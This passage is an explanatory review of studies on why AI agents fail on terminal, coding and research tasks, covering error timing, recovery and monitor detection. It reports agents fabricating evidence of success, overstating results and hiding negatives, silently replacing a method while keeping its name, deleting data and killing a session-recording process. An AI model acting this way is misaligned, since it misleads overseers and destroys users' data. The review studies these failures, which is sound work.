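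The researchers place the decisive error just after that command, when the agent took the message to mean that it lacked permission. Its next command created the folder without sudo, then called sudo again on the same line to add a user group. The shell runs the second half of such a line only if the first half succeeds, so the new sudo error meant that the folder now existed. But the agent concluded that it could not write to /srv, so it created the folder and set the access rules in its home directory instead.

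A stricter annotator might not count the first command as a mistake. Rahman and colleagues count a step as wrong only if the agent commits to a decision that was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and that leads away from a solution. Even under this definition, the first mistake does not necessarily decide the outcome, because a later step can undo it.

The earliest fault that led to a failure often differs from the step that people mark as decisive. Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that waited for Alex Turner, marked the earliest such fault in 88 runs where other researchers had already marked the decisive step. They were the same step in 40 runs. In 37, the fault came earlier, by a median of three steps, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the agent later acted on. In the other 11, the fault came after the marked step. In most of these,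 the agent had repaired the "decisive" error and then failed because of a different one.

### How early terminal tasks go wrong

Zhao and colleagues studied Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that an agent passes only if it leaves the machine in the right state. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempted 89 tasks in three harnesses. Of the 1,794 complete runs, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed run and chose the final labels. The models date from 2025, so current agents may fail less often or in different ways.

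The annotators marked three points in each failed run:

- the decisive error, which settled the failure when judged afterwards
- lock-in, after which the agent never got back on course
- the first outward sign that something was wrong, such as an error message (if there was one)

Half of the failed runs had made the decisive error by step 7, had locked in by about step 12 and had shown an outward sign by about step 16. The median failed run lasted 27 steps.

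The median delay between the decisive error and lock-in within a single run was one step. This is shorter than the gap between steps 7 and 12 because those figures are separate medians across all runs. The error and lock-in fell on the same step in 39% of failed runs, but in about 20%, the agent had more than ten steps to correct itself.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent took this to mean success. But a command of that form also prints no error when the search finds nothing, and the agent was still in the original folder. From step 6, it built the whole site in the wrong folder. An error message revealed that the folder was not a repository, but not until step 23.

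The agent could presumably still have saved this run after lock-in at step 6, for example by locating the repository at step 23 and copying its pages there. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that lock-in describes only what they observed, and that they don't know whether recovery was possible. The same model might have corrected the mistake on another attempt.

The opening steps may be no riskier than later ones, even though the median decisive error came at step 7. The average was step 11.9, and if every step carried the same risk, that average would imply a median of 8, close to the observed 7. The researchers also left out runs that timed out or crashed, and those may have contained more late mistakes.

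### What lay behind the decisive errors

| Cause of the decisive error | Group | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting on an unchecked assumption | Epistemic | 30.7% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | Competence | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | Epistemic | 14.9% |
| Failing to carry out a reasonable strategy | Competence | 8.8% |
| An outside obstacle | Environment | 8.8% |
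| Misreading output | Epistemic | 4.4% |
| Carrying on despite contrary evidence | Epistemic | 4.1% |
| Acting before basic checks | Epistemic | 3.7% |

Zhao and colleagues call an error epistemic if the agent ignored, forgot or misread available information that it needed to avoid the error. These errors made up 57.9% of the total and were the largest group for every combination of model and harness, with shares from 44% to 80%.

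Only 8.8% of the failures were execution failures in the narrowest sense, where the agent had a reasonable strategy but failed to carry it out. But execution also includes checking the machine's state and making sure the result meets the requirements, so many of the epistemic errors are execution failures too. Failures caused by a lack of knowledge are harder to classify, because an agent that lacks knowledge could either choose an unsuitable method or misuse a suitable one.

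The groups can be hard to tell apart. In the website run, the agent may not have known that its command could do nothing and still give no error, which would be a gap in its knowledge. Or it may have known this but not checked which folder it was in, and the record would show the same command.

The harness also affected how often runs succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 19% of its runs in MiniSWE, a minimal harness, and 40% in Terminus2, the benchmark's own harness. With 89 tasks in each harness, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two harnesses differ in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference helped.

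### What agents did after lock-in

After lock-in, the most common behavior was running checks that could no longer change the outcome, which happened in 28% of the failed runs. Fixing the wrong problem was the main activity in 24% of runs but took up 39% of all steps after lock-in. The agent stopped soon after lock-in in 18% of runs, kept repeating the same approach in 15%, and mainly claimed success with fabricated evidence in another 15%.

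Fabrication appeared in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of it began at or after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure and not a cause. The timing is weak evidence for this because an agent that starts faking a result has stopped trying to correct its work, and annotators place lock-in where successful correction ends. Fabrication and lock-in would therefore tend to coincide even if the agent could still have solved the task.

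Errors were common in successful runs too, with 71% containing at least one. Error signals, such as failed commands, appeared about as often in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). Among runs with signals, agents responded to at least one before lock-in in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs. This comparison favors the successful runs because they never lock in, so a response at any point counts, whereas half of the failed runs had locked in by about step 12.

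Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could detect failure during a run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening parts of 600 runs, without their outcomes, and judged whether each run had already locked in. Its positive judgments were correct 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of lock-in cases when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in.

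Access to the requirements helped the monitor most with errors that look normal on their own. Detection of ignored requirements rose from 3% to 22%, while detection of outside obstacles rose only from 38% to 42%. Some of the misses were probably unavoidable, because whether a run has locked in depends on what the agent does next, which the monitor had no access to.

### Root mistakes and cascades

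Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench (where agents fix reported problems in real software) and 102 from biological data analysis. People marked or verified which steps were wrong. A Gemini model then sorted 6,967 mistakes from the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench runs into ten families and judged whether each mistake was new (a root mistake) or resulted from an earlier one (a cascade). The table shows five of the families, and its last column is the product of the previous two.

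| Family of mistakes | All mistakes | Root share | Approximate root mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action, such as an invalid command | 3,144 | 35% | 1,100 |
| Planning | 1,674 | 46% | 770 |
| Reasoning | 749 | 69% | 520 |
| Tools and environment | 479 | 75% | 360 |
| Memory | 86 | 74% | 60 |

Invalid commands are common, but most result from an earlier mistake. For example, an agent may assume that a package is installed and then issue five commands that fail because it isn't. The assumption is the root mistake, and the failed commands cascade from it. Fixing the commands one at a time would not correct the assumption.

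Action mistakes account for about 35% of root mistakes (those that start a new problem), more than any other kind, because they are so numerous. Rahman and colleagues conclude instead that failures originate mainly in reasoning, memory and assumptions about tools. Mistakes of those kinds are more likely than action mistakes to be root mistakes, but each kind is less common. Memory mistakes, for example, are usually root mistakes but are rare.

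Reasoning and planning together account for 46% of first mistakes across the runs, compared with 24% for actions. The most common type of mistake in the whole collection was a strategy that could not solve the task. This type is the closest thing in these records to a count of bad ideas, but model judges agree poorly on such specific types.

Root mistakes fall from 58% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This fits the higher error rates after wrong steps described earlier, since problems the agent leaves unresolved keep causing new ones. Wrong assumptions about tools and the environment occur mostly early, falling from 14% of mistakes to about 3%. Faulty final checks and premature claims of completion appear mainly towards the end.

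### Noticing a mistake and recovering from it

After a first mistake, 69.5% of runs never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake. When it did, it was usually reacting to an error message. It caught the mistake without an error message in only about one run in seven.

Agents recovered far more often in software runs than in terminal runs (72% against 19%), a difference the averages don't show. Yet they overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time when fixing software, while they usually noticed it on terminal tasks.

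Rahman and colleagues attribute this to the feedback the tasks provide. Suppose an agent edits the wrong function in a repository. It runs the tests, sees one fail, changes the code again and sees the test pass. By using the tests, it has reached a working repair, though it may never write that its first edit was wrong. On a terminal task, an error may show that a command failed without showing the correct final state of the machine. The agent can admit the mistake and still not know how to fix it or how to tell whether a fix worked.

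Within each kind of task, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. Software runs recovered 76% of the time in both cases, and terminal runs recovered 18% of the time when the agent noticed and 16% when it didn't. (The software comparison must leave out some runs, since both rates are above the overall software rate of 72%.) Noticing looks harmful when the two kinds of task are combined, because most of the agents that noticed were working on terminal tasks, where recovery is rare either way.

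The feedback explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody removed the tests from the software tasks or added visible tests to the terminal tasks. The tasks also differ in other ways. For example, an agent can usually undo a bad edit to a file under version control, but a terminal command may delete something permanently. Rahman and colleagues call the comparison between domains directional because it rests on smaller samples than their other results.

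### Failures with no turning point

In about 43% of failed runs, the annotators found no first mistake. Rahman and colleagues describe these as failures that build up gradually. Some may also involve decisions that were reasonable at the time but turned out badly, or hidden requirements that the agent couldn't have known. A method that looks for a single bad step can't explain these failures.

Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, assigned a decisive error to all 1,184 of their failures. The two groups of annotators were probably answering different questions. With hindsight, an annotator can nearly always find a step that the agent should have done differently, but often that step wasn't wrong on the evidence available at the time. The benchmark can't explain the difference, because even among the failed terminal runs of Rahman and colleagues, 43% had no first mistake. Both studies also took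 many runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer, so some of the runs may be identical.

The definition also changes how flawed the successful runs look. Zhao and colleagues found errors in 71% of them, but Rahman and colleagues marked a mistake in only 23% of successful terminal runs.

### Silent failures and hidden damage

Rahman and colleagues report that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs were silent failures, meaning they ended on a step that annotators had labeled correct. This somewhat overstates the danger, because about half of those runs had no marked mistakes at all and so could only end on a step labeled correct. Among failed runs with a marked mistake, the figure is closer to 70%.

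Even that may be too high. The annotators judged the agent's decisions, not the output it got back, so a correct last step can still return an error message. The last step can also look correct when the damage was done earlier. In the website run, the agent could have stopped at step 22 with a full set of pages and no error message.

Runs that pass can also do damage. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project, so it cleared the largest folder it found. That folder held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved. In another run that passed, the agent killed the process that was recording its session.

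Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs for unsafe actions, and their main judge flagged 65. Most overwrote files, deleted data or destroyed databases. Three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% the agent had not acknowledged any risk. Annotators had labeled 54% of the flagged steps correct, because a harmful deletion doesn't always stop the agent from solving its task.

Depending on the judge, only 3 to 14 of about 1,150 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible destructive action. Most of the runs took place in isolated test environments, but the same rate could be serious for an agent with access to a company's only copy of its data.

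### Do longer tasks fail differently?

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens tasks by adding necessary operations or joining several tasks into one. The researchers collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Success rates fell as tasks got longer in all four domains. On the robot tasks, the GPT-5 model succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length, then 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew.

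Part of the fall on websites and operating systems may come from how the researchers chose tasks. They started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had just solved, and some of those successes would have been lucky. In the robot tests, the model wrote a complete plan before the robot moved, so it had no chance to see a mistake and recover. The robot results are therefore evidence about planning, not about carrying out a plan step by step.

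The researchers report that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their main chart sorts failures by domain, so it can't show a change with length. The records of Rahman and colleagues give little support for a growing memory problem. Memory mistakes made up 1.2% of the total and stayed rare throughout the runs. They could still become more common on longer tasks, because the late part of a run isn't the same as a longer task.

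Some of the disagreement could arise because the studies label the same failure differently. Suppose an agent is told not to touch a payments database but changes it fifty steps later. HORIZON calls this catastrophic forgetting, even if the instruction is still in the context. Zhao and colleagues would probably call it neglect of the specification, and Rahman and colleagues could count it as a planning mistake, because their planning family includes ignored constraints.

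### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues examined 95 failures of multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks, to see whether the record of each run contained evidence against the error. In 68 of them (72%), an observation or message contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those 68, at least one agent had received this evidence, but none acted on it.

The agents usually did not mention the evidence. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the failures, but no response fully removed the error. A typical response changed the next action but kept the false belief behind the error, so the problem returned in another form.

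The sample contains only failed runs, so it leaves out any that an agent saved by acting on such evidence. Engineering agents may also do better, because a failing test is harder to overlook than a doubtful remark from another agent.

A Claude model annotated the records, and no human checked how reliably it applied the categories. In 59% of the runs with a human-marked decisive step, the earliest fault the model chose was within one step of that mark. This is only a rough check, because the earliest fault and the decisive step can be different steps.

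### How far to trust the labels

None of these studies corrected the supposed mistake and ran the agent again. Without that, an annotator can argue that an error was decisive but can't prove it. One successful rerun wouldn't be enough either, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt without help. In the Toolathlon runs that Lee analyzed, about 10% of repeat attempts at failed tasks succeeded. A proper test would restart many copies of the run from the same point, half with the correction and half without. If 60% succeeded with it and 50% without it, the error would explain little of the failure.

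Knowing the outcome or seeing a model's suggestions can also influence annotators. In the biology runs, the annotation screen showed the correct answer next to the agent's, along with suggestions from a model. Zhao and colleagues gave their annotators a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. Two people who start from the same draft may agree partly because both accepted its choices, so the annotators' high agreement isn't fully independent evidence that the labels are right.

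The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. For the annotators who worked with Rahman and colleagues, κ was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step came first. Two model judges reached 0.66 on the family of a mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root mistake or a cascade, but only 0.30 on its specific type. If chance agreement on types were 10%, a κ of 0.30 would mean that the judges chose the same type just 37% of the time. Rahman and colleagues therefore avoid conclusions about individual types, and the finding that a flawed strategy was the most common mistake deserves the same caution.

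The HORIZON researchers checked their model judge on 40 failed runs. The judge's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, higher than the 0.61 between two humans. The judge may be very good, or it may only label runs the way that one annotator does.

Models are much worse at finding the first mistake by themselves. Rahman and colleagues tested six frontier models, and the best picked the right step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Allowing an error of up to three steps raised the best results to about half, and a small model that the researchers trained on human labels did better. For now, a model can help sort mistakes that people have already found, but its unsupervised account of where a run went wrong is doubtful.

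Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. Wang and colleagues searched all 58 runs of one multi-agent system and found that 26 had crashed when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. In 4 of those 25 runs, the human annotators blamed the agent whose request had been blocked, and in the other 21 they blamed a different agent.

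## What agents did when left to run a whole research project

In a whole research project, the agent has to find an idea as well as carry it out. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) is the most controlled test of this, built from five machine learning papers published in 2025. It kept each paper's data, its evaluation scripts and the older methods it had tried to beat, but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a method that beat the strongest older one, the baseline. When the researchers put the original methods back, they got close to the published scores, so every task had at least one working solution in the same set-up.

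The five papers deal with learning new categories without forgetting old ones, splitting materials-science text into units for a language model, matching images with captions, explaining predictions about time series, and choosing which past experience a reinforcement learning system should learn from. Each task has one main sub-task and several others, usually with different data sets, for a total of 39 sub-tasks.

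### One win in fifteen runs

A GPT-5 agent attempted each task three times, with 12 hours, one GPU and $10 of model use per attempt. It got a valid score on the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, so it could usually make an experiment work, but its new method beat the baseline it started with in only one. On average, it completed 26.5% of all sub-tasks.

The winning run was on time-series explanation. On one of the task's two measures, the agent scored 0.589, compared with 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the other, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline averages a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. The agent beat the published method on average, but not on both measures.

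That run is evidence that the agent can find a method competitive with one from a leading conference, but not that it can do so reliably. Its other two runs on the task averaged about 42% of the published score. One success in 15 runs is also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.2% to 32%.

Scores close to the published ones can be misleading too. The agent's best run on learning new categories reached 94% of the published result, but the baseline already reached about 99% of it.

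Garikaparthi and colleagues then tried other set-ups, apparently with one run per task. They gave Claude Code and Codex, the commercial harnesses from Anthropic and OpenAI, 24 hours and $20 for each task.

| Set-up | Average share of the published score | Sub-tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, three runs per task | 39% | 27% |
| GPT-5 with a hint about the method | 53% | 56% |
| GPT-5 with a tool for parallel jobs | 13% | 11% |
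| Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | 24% | 43% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | 62% | 63% |

Claude Code's average is low mainly because three of its five main sub-tasks count as zero. It reached 98.5% of the published score on learning new categories. The researchers rejected its result on matching images with captions because the agent had combined the best scores of two incompatible configurations and presented them as one method. Codex was better at debugging and produced a valid score on every main sub-task. Even so, none of the runs in the last four rows beat its baseline.

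### When the agent knew the answer

The hint briefly described the missing method's main idea, without code or settings. Even with the hint, the agent never beat the baseline, which suggests that a lack of good ideas was not the only obstacle.

The clearest case is the reinforcement learning task. The published method trains a generator to produce artificial experience, which the learning system then uses alongside real experience. The agent's plan described this correctly, but its generator never produced anything, so the store for artificial experience was empty at every checkpoint. The system ended with an average return of 71, compared with 4,101 for the published method. This result is not evidence for or against the idea, because the program never used it.

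Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution held the agent back more than ideas did. Results from the speedrun benchmark, which gave agents descriptions of improvements known to work, support this. The hint may still have helped somewhat, since agents with one had a higher average score and completed twice as many sub-tasks, but scores varied so widely between ordinary runs that the difference could be luck.

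Without hints, the agents' ideas were also narrow. In more than 20 runs on learning new categories, every method combined small trainable add-ons to the model with a penalty for changing important weights. For the materials-science task, the original researchers had collected thousands of documents and trained a model on them. The agents only wrote text-matching rules, which took far less work.

### Misjudging jobs, time and effort

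An agent running long experiments has to know whether they are still making progress. In one Claude Code run, the agent mistook a crashed training job for one that was still working. The training log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked it at least six times that evening, the last time more than nine hours after the log had stopped growing, and noticed that the time stamp was stuck. But the computer's memory use had risen, so the agent guessed that the program was still running and hadn't yet written its output to the file.

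Another agent made the opposite mistake. It started three training jobs at once, saw empty logs and cancelled all three after 52 minutes without establishing whether they had failed or just not logged anything yet. The tool for running jobs in parallel was meant to let agents test more ideas, but they spent the time on coordination problems instead. Both agents relied on indirect signs of progress, but it would have been better to check whether the number of completed training steps had risen.

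More time didn't solve these problems. The GPT-5 agent made most of its gains early and usually stopped improving after about nine hours. When Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10, the agent used much of the extra budget on retries and the results didn't improve.

Agents can also spend time on the wrong part of a problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* describes an agent that had to estimate hidden physical quantities in six problems and was scored on the average. A score of −12.1 on one problem pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this problem as the main weakness, but after one failed attempt to improve it, the agent turned to a problem it had already won and raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79. This added only 0.07 to the average, whereas halving the −12.1 would have added about 1. The agent believed a lack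 of data limited its score on the worst problem, which may have been true, but it gave up after very little testing.

### Flaws that agents found and left in

That example comes from AutoResearchEval, whose 100 tasks are based on published work in seven scientific fields. Each task gives the agent what was known before the paper and the open question, but not the paper's method or findings. In 30 tasks, the agent can measure its progress against a target. The other 70 are open-ended, so the researchers judge whether the agent's process was sound, not whether it reached the published answer.

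Eight combinations of model and harness attempted each task once, for a total of 800 runs. Each agent had to plan, search the literature, experiment, analyze, write a report and review its own work. A second agent then read each run's logs, code, data and report and marked which of 45 failure patterns it found, averaging about 16 per run.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Finding a critical flaw but leaving the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
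| Overstating results while hiding negative ones | 78.1% |
| Drawing a conclusion that the method doesn't support | 77.5% |
| Describing a method that the code doesn't follow | 72.1% |
| Relying on circular checks or other shortcuts | 69.0% |
| Measuring something other than what the task requires | 68.1% |

The first row shows that in 660 runs (82.5%), the agent wrote down a serious problem with its own work during self-review and then reported the same conclusion anyway. This percentage is not the share of runs that failed.

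One run on forecasting the energy use of buildings shows how this happens, although the researchers classified it under a closely related pattern. The agent reported that a simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network. But the neural network had hardly learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent knew that more than 60% was typical. The agent called its main finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review. It could have retrained the network or compared the simple model with a basic forecast, but it did neither and left the 22.4% figure at the start of the abstract.

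The researchers attribute most of the failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning that agents don't reliably check their work, act on what they find and question their approach. They think the problem lies in the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. The study's design can't establish this, because no model ran in two harnesses (six ran in Claude Code, one in Codex and one in Gemini CLI) and all eight worked under the same rules. Those rules didn't require an agent to change its report after a bad review. A harness that rejected reports with unresolved flaws might have produced very different results.

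The 82.5% figure is uncertain. The judging agent agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs, with a κ of 0.75 across all patterns, but the researchers don't report agreement for each pattern. They also say they are less confident in the group that includes this pattern, because it requires judging what the agent understood. Nobody applied the same checklist to human research, and many human papers also admit limitations that weaken their main claims, so it's unclear how much worse the agents are.

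Crashes, numerical errors and similar engineering problems made up only 7.9% of everything the judge marked, partly because only seven of the 45 patterns belong to this group. Those seven were also less common, each appearing in about 18% of runs on average, compared with 39% for the others. The 7.9% doesn't include every execution failure, because the researchers put code that doesn't follow the described method in a different group.

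### Six days on an unpublished question

If agents can handle most of the engineering, more time and money might let them produce good research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether changing a language model's weights can separate and control its personality traits. The other was about how to detect, without access to the right answers, when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data.

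An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented GPUs and full web access. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personality paper received a 2 and the alarm paper a 1, both clear rejections.

Poor engineering doesn't explain those scores. The agents searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing, the agent traced the crashes to a missing system directory and fixed the problem. People had to repair one bug in the harness. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of 11 colleagues had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

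The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so a lack of initial ideas doesn't explain the scores either. The agents began to struggle when they had to test those hypotheses and decide what to do next.

Some failures came from poor project management. In the alarm project, the agent tried and rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of trying a new approach, it wrote a paper arguing that the search had failed. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. They also lost track of instructions, a problem that Kirgis and colleagues call instruction drift. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, and one agent skipped the paid review it had been told to get.

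The agents also showed poor scientific judgment. They tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificially altered data, then treated weak negative results as findings. In the alarm project, after a few measurements of the model's internal workings were unsuccessful, the agent claimed that no such measurement offered an advantage, which the reviewer called a huge leap. AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections during the project, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, much like the AutoResearchEval agents that found a flaw and left it in.

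These results are the strongest evidence so far that execution, in the narrow sense of writing and running code, is no longer always the bottleneck. An agent that drops its most ambitious hypothesis after one small experiment may have written flawless code, but it hasn't given the idea a fair test. Better programming would not fix this, because it is a failure of judgment as well as execution.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. This agent had the opposite budget problem, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and leaving little to test the best one properly. It found real data in which conditions had changed, a kind of data the first agent had hardly used, but it still made no original contribution.

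Two questions can't show how often agents would fail at research. An agent whose papers were good enough half the time would still fail both trials one time in four. The detailed reviews are more informative than the count because outsiders can check the specific errors in the published material. But the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in their own way. No human researcher attempted the questions in the same six days, and the original authors had worked for months. The agents also had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing worth publishing.

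A bug in the OpenClaw harness made the agent lose some of its accumulated context before each restart, 14 times in one project and five times in the other. These losses may have contributed to the forgotten instructions, but they probably did not cause all the failures, because similar problems appeared in the Codex repeat, which did not use OpenClaw.

Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. This could have affected how they designed the study and read the logs. They asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the finding on engineering was more favorable to the agents than most had expected. The collaborators still disagree about whether the main weakness was creativity, judgment or an inability to abandon an early conclusion, and the records of what the agents did don't settle the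 question.

### How implementation drift replaces a method

In the shadow evaluations, agents gave up on ideas openly, but an agent can also keep an idea's name while replacing its method. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports this in three of four attempts to produce a machine learning paper with little human help. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code did the programming with Claude models from 2025. Three attempts failed and one led to an accepted paper.

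One of the failed projects combined two existing methods for an AI system that plans its actions. A world model predicts what may happen after each action, including chance events, and a tree search looks ahead through many possible sequences of actions. The new idea was to train them together, so that the world model would learn from planning errors which predictions mattered most. A researcher whose earlier work had inspired the project thought the idea worth pursuing but warned that it would need a lot of computing power.

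The project then went wrong in several steps:

1. The agent wrote a planner that could handle one situation at a time, but its training program sent a whole batch.
2. Getting the planner to process batches multiplied the work. After an hour, the program had completed less than 1% of the required training steps.
3. The run hit the time limit of the cloud service. The agent treated the slow training as an error to fix by changing the method, instead of looking for a way to make the search affordable.
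4. It rewrote the program around an actor-critic method, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. This is a common approach and much faster, but the tree search was gone.

This is implementation drift on a larger scale than the swapped optimizer in the earlier training example. Each change can look sensible. The rewritten program ran, and it still trained the world model and the decision-making part together. But the project was supposed to test whether tree search improves planning when chance events matter, and no score from a program without tree search can show whether it does.

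A second agent reviewed the experiment, noticed the change, and called the method's name misleading because the program no longer did what the name described. It also found that the test would have been useless even without the drift, because both the new method and the baseline avoided every disaster in the simple game the first agent had chosen. The first agent had also used only one random seed.

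The idea and the plan were partly at fault. Training progressed at less than 1% per hour, so the full run would have taken more than four days, but the plan allowed six hours on one GPU. A careful engineer might have made the planner faster, but might also have concluded that the project didn't fit the available compute. Switching to a method that needs less compute is reasonable if the researcher discloses the switch and changes the research question to match. The drift is harmful when the agent reports the substitute experiment as a test of the original idea.

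In the second failed project, the new method was in the code but had no effect. It was meant to train a world model to preserve the image features a vision-language model detects, rather than every pixel. The agent wrote the new training objective, but one command blocked its signal from reaching the part of the model it was meant to train. The program also passed in zeros instead of the real rewards, so another part had nothing to learn from. The baseline scored 95% below its established performance, which made any comparison with it meaningless.

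These cases show that implementation drift happens and how it can happen, but not how common it is. Trehan and Chopra studied only four ideas, identified the failures by reading the records, and changed their system along the way without testing each change separately. Newer models may also drift less. In AutoResearchEval, code and description disagreed in 72.1% of runs, which is some evidence that the wider problem persisted in 2026, but that figure includes mismatches with other causes.

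### Claiming success too early

Drift is harder to catch when the agent reports that everything worked. Trehan and Chopra found that their agents repeatedly claimed success despite clear failures, and called ordinary results the first of their kind. This happened partly because the evaluating agent relied on reports written during the experiment instead of the raw logs. If the first report was too optimistic, the error passed into the evaluation and then into the paper.

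The reinforcement learning agent with the empty store made similar claims while it was still working. Late in the run, it described its program as in a "strong state" when the average return was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. It then kept tuning the program, which had never worked. Garikaparthi and colleagues note that such statements came after a code change or the start of a job, not after a measurement.

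Unlike the agents in the 2025 attempts, those in the shadow evaluations withdrew their ambitious early claims when the evidence was weak, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught each case because it had instructions to check their work. Better models, those instructions, or both may explain the difference. Honest reporting wasn't enough to produce good research, though, because both agents' experiments were weak.

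In Trehan and Chopra's one successful project, the agents first tried to detect attempts to bypass a language model's safety training by measuring how much the model's answers to the same prompt varied. This didn't work, so they investigated why instead. The resulting paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. Trehan and Chopra had picked this project because it looked the easiest to carry out, but they still had to point out faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that were played down in the first draft.

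## Long software projects: benchmarks and reports from working use

People keep changing a piece of software for years, whereas a research project ends with a paper. If an agent writes a function that misreads dates, the function stays in the repository after the session ends, and the next agent builds on it, usually without any record of why it was written that way. Sinha and colleagues found that some models do worse when their own wrong answers are still in the context. Clearing the context can help with that, but it doesn't fix a faulty function in the repository.

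Most coding benchmarks can't show this problem because they start every task from working code that people wrote. Several newer ones make the agent build on the code it wrote in earlier steps.

### How one broken test spreads through a project

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen et al., 2026) groups changes from the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a coherent piece of new functionality. An agent receives each milestone after submitting the milestones it depends on. Hidden tests then check each submission. On average, 17 tests cover the new behavior and 6,218 check that existing behavior still works.

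Agents worked through the same milestones in two settings. In the independent setting, the agent started each milestone from the project's real code at that point, so its earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. In the continuous setting, it built on its own earlier code. Frontier models scored over 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38%, by Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, a machine learning library, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. Since the milestones were the same, the drop must come from the agent's earlier work, either through flaws in the code or through the longer history the agent had to manage.

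The scoring makes the drop look larger than it might otherwise. Each milestone's score combines two measures:

recall = new tests that now pass / new tests required

precision = (new tests that now pass + 1) / (new tests that now pass + old tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose an agent passes 15 of 17 new tests and breaks 60 old ones, about 1% of the total. Its recall is 88%, its precision is 16/76 = 21%, and its score is only 34%. The same breakage may also count again at later milestones until the agent repairs it. An agent could therefore score 38% while building most of the new features. But the agents also did poorly on a simpler measure, as even the best configuration passed every test on only 13% of milestones.

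Recall and precision also developed differently over a project, with agents adding new functionality at a nearly steady rate while precision soon stopped improving. To find out why, Deng and colleagues tracked each test that switched from passing to failing, recording its state at every later milestone until the agent repaired it or the project ended. They call this record an error chain. As projects went on, new mistakes made up a shrinking share of the events in these chains, while a growing share were failures inherited from earlier milestones or tests that could no longer run.

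A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared the agent's code with the real project's code and classified the original causes. About 57% of events belonged to chains that began with a logic error, where the agent changed the right thing but wrote the change incorrectly. The other chains began with a missing component or an unnecessary change. This is evidence for failure in execution, but the agents had detailed specifications, so they had little chance to fail through a bad idea.

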